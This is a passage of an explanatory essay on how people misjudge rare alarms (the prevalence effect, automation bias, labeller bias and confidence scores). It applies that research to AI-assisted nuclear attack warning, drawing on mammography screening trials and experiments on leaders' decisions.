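Limiting the AI's role would be much safer. If an alert only prompted an analyst to look at the satellite and radar data, a false alert every 100 days would take a few minutes to check.

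## How people judge alarms that are almost always false

Even if AI can only prompt an analyst to look at other data, a badly calibrated score could do harm if the analyst judges alerts poorly. That may happen, because experiments show that people miss more targets when targets are rare and often accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong.

### The prevalence effect

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

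Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialists at an American hospital. They spread the images over nine months so that cancer remained at about 1% of cases. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

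The two settings differed in the consequences of an error as well as in the number of cancers. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that a false positive would not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may have made them more willing to report cancer. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the difference in settings but think it unlikely that radiologists were less motivated when they believed the patients were real.

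American airport screeners also found more weapons when weapons were common, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. They searched five sets of X-rays, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They did better on that set, and the improvement lasted through the fifth, when banned objects were rare again.

The effect may be stronger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from a phone game in which players search luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. A warning crew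 would have the same problem, and even 0.15% is about 550 times the daily base rate in the reference case.

### Does the threshold move, or does perception get worse?

People could miss rare targets because they demand stronger evidence before saying "yes" (a higher threshold, in signal detection terms) or because they become worse at telling targets from other objects (a lower d′). Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* gives error rates that help separate the two. Ten young adults searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool. The last column is calculated from their average error rates, using the normal model.

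| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Misses tripled, but false alarms fell by more than 90%. The volunteers became more reluctant to say "yes", while their ability to tell the pictures apart, measured by d′, hardly changed.

Raising the threshold is a sensible response to rarity. If both errors are equally bad, the best threshold rises by about 1.0 standard deviation when the share of pictures with a tool falls from 50% to 2%. The volunteers raised theirs by about 0.8. An ideal observer with the same d′ who set the threshold this way in the reference case would miss 94% of attacks.

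Fleck and Mitroff explain their results differently. They let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer, and the miss rate for the rarest tools fell to 10%, the same as at medium prevalence. They concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. This is plausible for a task in which people answered in under three seconds, but less likely for radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

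Other evidence suggests that perception also suffers. People look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. The error rates in Evans and colleagues' study imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

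A crew may fail to report a missile because they doubted the signal or because they never noticed it, and these failures need different remedies. A commander can lower the crew's threshold by telling them to report anything doubtful, though this produces more false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't help if nobody noticed the missile.

A raised threshold also causes problems when the software has already accounted for how rare attacks are. Suppose a calibrated model in the reference case gives a 50% chance of attack. An officer who discounts that score because attacks almost never happen would be counting their rarity twice, and could dismiss an even chance as a remote one. Discounting would be right if the model had been trained on balanced data and left uncorrected, so the officer needs to know whether the score already includes the prior odds.

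### Would drills help?

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. People found more rare targets only when the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets and told them whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. A more recent study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), takes a similar approach by adding known test targets to the search.

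Warning crews already practise with simulated attacks, which could serve the same purpose as the hidden test cases if they were unannounced. But with one unannounced drill a month, the reference case would have 12,000 drills for every real attack, so until a crew had ruled out a drill, an alarm would almost certainly be one. Announcing the drills avoids this problem, but the crew then expects a target, which makes the drill poor practice for noticing one when none is expected.

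### How labellers' mistakes reach the model

People also affect AI warnings long before an alarm, because many models learn from examples that people have labelled. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how the prevalence effect passes from labellers into a model. They ran contests for 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. The users had to pick out blasts, a kind of cancerous white blood cell.

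In every version, blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images each user saw were test images with known answers, and the user learned the right answer after each one. Blasts made up 20% of the test images in some contests and 50% in others. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

When blasts made up 20% of the test images, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer of them and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, so the two error rates were much closer. Part of this shift may have come from the images themselves, because adding blasts to the test images raised the share of blasts among all the images a user saw from 20% to 30%.

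Combining several people's labels helped, but it didn't remove the bias. When Epping and colleagues combined nine yes-or-no answers per image in the 20% condition, the group still missed 28% of blasts. A neural network trained on those labels missed 24% on new images, so it had picked up most of the labelers' reluctance to report blasts. The models' confidence scores were worse calibrated than the labels in every condition.

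In an earlier experiment, where only 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of the blasts and a majority vote of seven people missed slightly more. If most people would miss a target, a majority vote becomes more likely to miss it as the group grows.

The best results came from recalibrating the group's probabilities on the test images with the formula

log odds after correction = α × (log odds before correction) + β

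where α and β are fitted to the known answers. In the 20% condition, this cut the group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%, and the model trained on those labels missed the fewest blasts. Recalibrating each person separately was not enough. After that step, about 75% of the images with an average score between 29% and 43% were really blasts, so the average was far too low and the group missed more than half of the blasts.

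Analysts who label ambiguous tracks for a missile classifier could introduce the same bias, and the same correction could work there because the answers for real launches are known. Developers would have to simulate attacks, however, and this experiment suggests that the number they showed the labellers would affect what the labellers reported and what the model learned.

### Ignoring alarms and trusting machines

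People who receive many false alarms may stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. This is a poor strategy because if 75% of alarms are real and both errors are equally bad, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. A crew that matched its response rate in this way would respond to about one in 38 alarms from the system that raises a false alarm every 27 years.

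The effect does not always appear in real work. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues studied collision alerts at American air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the alerts were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the real ones. Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their own screens, so a false one causes them little trouble. The American crews of 1979 and 1980 could also compare alarms with direct sensor data, and they kept taking precautions after repeated false alarms.

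Automation bias is the opposite habit, accepting a machine's answer without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

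People may defer to chatbots in the same way. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that Wharton researchers found users relied on AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A former senior official told the outlet that the Pentagon, in the rush to deploy such tools, may not have set up ways to keep users sharp.

If a system raised one false attack alarm every 27 years, an officer on shift a fifth of the time for 20 years would have about a 14% chance of ever seeing one. Most officers would therefore have no false attack alarms to learn from, which makes the cry-wolf effect less likely than it is with daily alerts. But they would have years of experience with the same software's reports of launches. If those reports were nearly always right, officers might trust an attack warning even though the model had never had a real attack to detect, but they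 might dismiss it if the software constantly flagged sunlight as missiles.

In the few real cases, people have both doubted false alarms and acted on them. Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted a new system, while American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's error. Rarity also doesn't always make people stricter about what they count as a threat. In experiments published by Levari and colleagues in 2018, volunteers who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces began to call milder ones threatening. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback determines which way people shift. Crews get plenty of feedback about launches but none about real attacks, so their standards for the two could shift in different directions.

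### Does showing a confidence score help?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested in 2020 whether a confidence score helps people decide when to trust a model. Participants used census data and a model's advice to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When they saw the model's confidence, they followed its advice more often when confidence was high and less often when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. The researchers suggested that knowing when a model is unsure helps only if the person knows something the model doesn't.

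Warning officers may well have information the model lacks, such as notice of a planned test or data from another sensor. This is an argument for keeping those sources separate from the model, because the officer has less to add if the model has already merged them into its score.

Confidence scores can also mislead people. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 study, gave people advice from AI whose stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. People relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one, and they had trouble noticing that the scores were wrong. Information about the AI's calibration helped them notice and reduced their reliance on bad advice, but it also made them distrust the AI and reject good advice.

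When alarms are frequent, people can learn from experience whether to trust a model's score. If a model gave every alarm a 90% chance of being real and that score were accurate, two alarms in a row would both be false only 1% of the time, so a crew that saw this happen would have good reason to doubt the score. At one false alarm every 27 years, two would take about half a century, and few people who saw the first would still be there for the second.

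Experiments of this kind use questions that people answer many times an hour and that the model often gets wrong. They are weak evidence of how an officer would interpret a 3% chance of nuclear attack, which looks low but is far above the risk on an ordinary day.

### A successful partnership in breast screening

Breast screening provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

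*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the study's final results in January 2026. The study counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
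| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and screening found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The improvement in the hit rate is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a gain of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period, so finding them raises the hit rate whether or not it helps the women. The trial still shows that AI can save radiologists a lot of work without more false positives or a clear rise in missed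 cancers.

Nobody could run such a trial for attack warning. The women in the AI group had about 420 cancers, and in the reference case 420 attacks would take 420,000 years to occur. The researchers also learned which cancers screening had missed, because those women later became ill or had another test, but a warning crew has no record of missed attacks to learn from.

Mammography also allows more time to check an alarm than attack warning does. Radiologists don't study each image for long, but a woman whose mammogram looks suspicious has further tests before anyone treats her for cancer, and a few days' delay seldom matters. In Blair's timeline, the president gives an order about 16 minutes after the first detection.

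Recognising launches is more like screening than recognising attacks is, because real launches and feedback are plentiful. The military could therefore compare crews working with and without AI. Such a trial could show whether AI helps people recognise missiles, but not whether it helps them recognise an attack.

Results may also be worse in everyday use than in a trial. Vision researchers wrote in a grant proposal listed on Grantome, a research funding database, that AI aids for medical images had been less effective in practice than theory predicted. They planned to test whether this was partly because disease is rare.

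### Leaders under time pressure

A president makes the final judgment about an alarm, with little practice reading sensor data and only minutes to decide. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge. They worry that AI will deliver warnings and interpretations faster than leaders can digest them, and that even accurate information can lead to disaster if a leader misreads it.

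Slovic and Lin base part of their argument on an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes in full. Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States could either win on the ground or end sooner, saving American troops, with a nuclear strike on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. In a separate group, told that the strike would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

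When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. The choice of options on a screen could therefore influence a leader as much as the accuracy of the figures does. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente make a related point in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* about a scene in the film *A House of Dynamite*, in which a president receives a card with a few options for retaliation, while restraint is barely visible.

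The experiment supports the claim about numbing better than the claim about AI. Participants were members of the public who received no AI advice, and they were deciding whether to start using nuclear weapons rather than how to respond to a warning. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, by Pogrebna and Paul, describes a workshop that came closer to the real situation. It used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, to prompt discussion among young specialists, so it is more useful for suggesting problems than for measuring them.

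Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses when AI adds to the pressure to act. Better calibration would address only part of their concern. A president who knew that an alarm had a 50% chance of being real would still have only a few minutes to weigh millions of deaths, and might have to choose from a short list of ways to retaliate.
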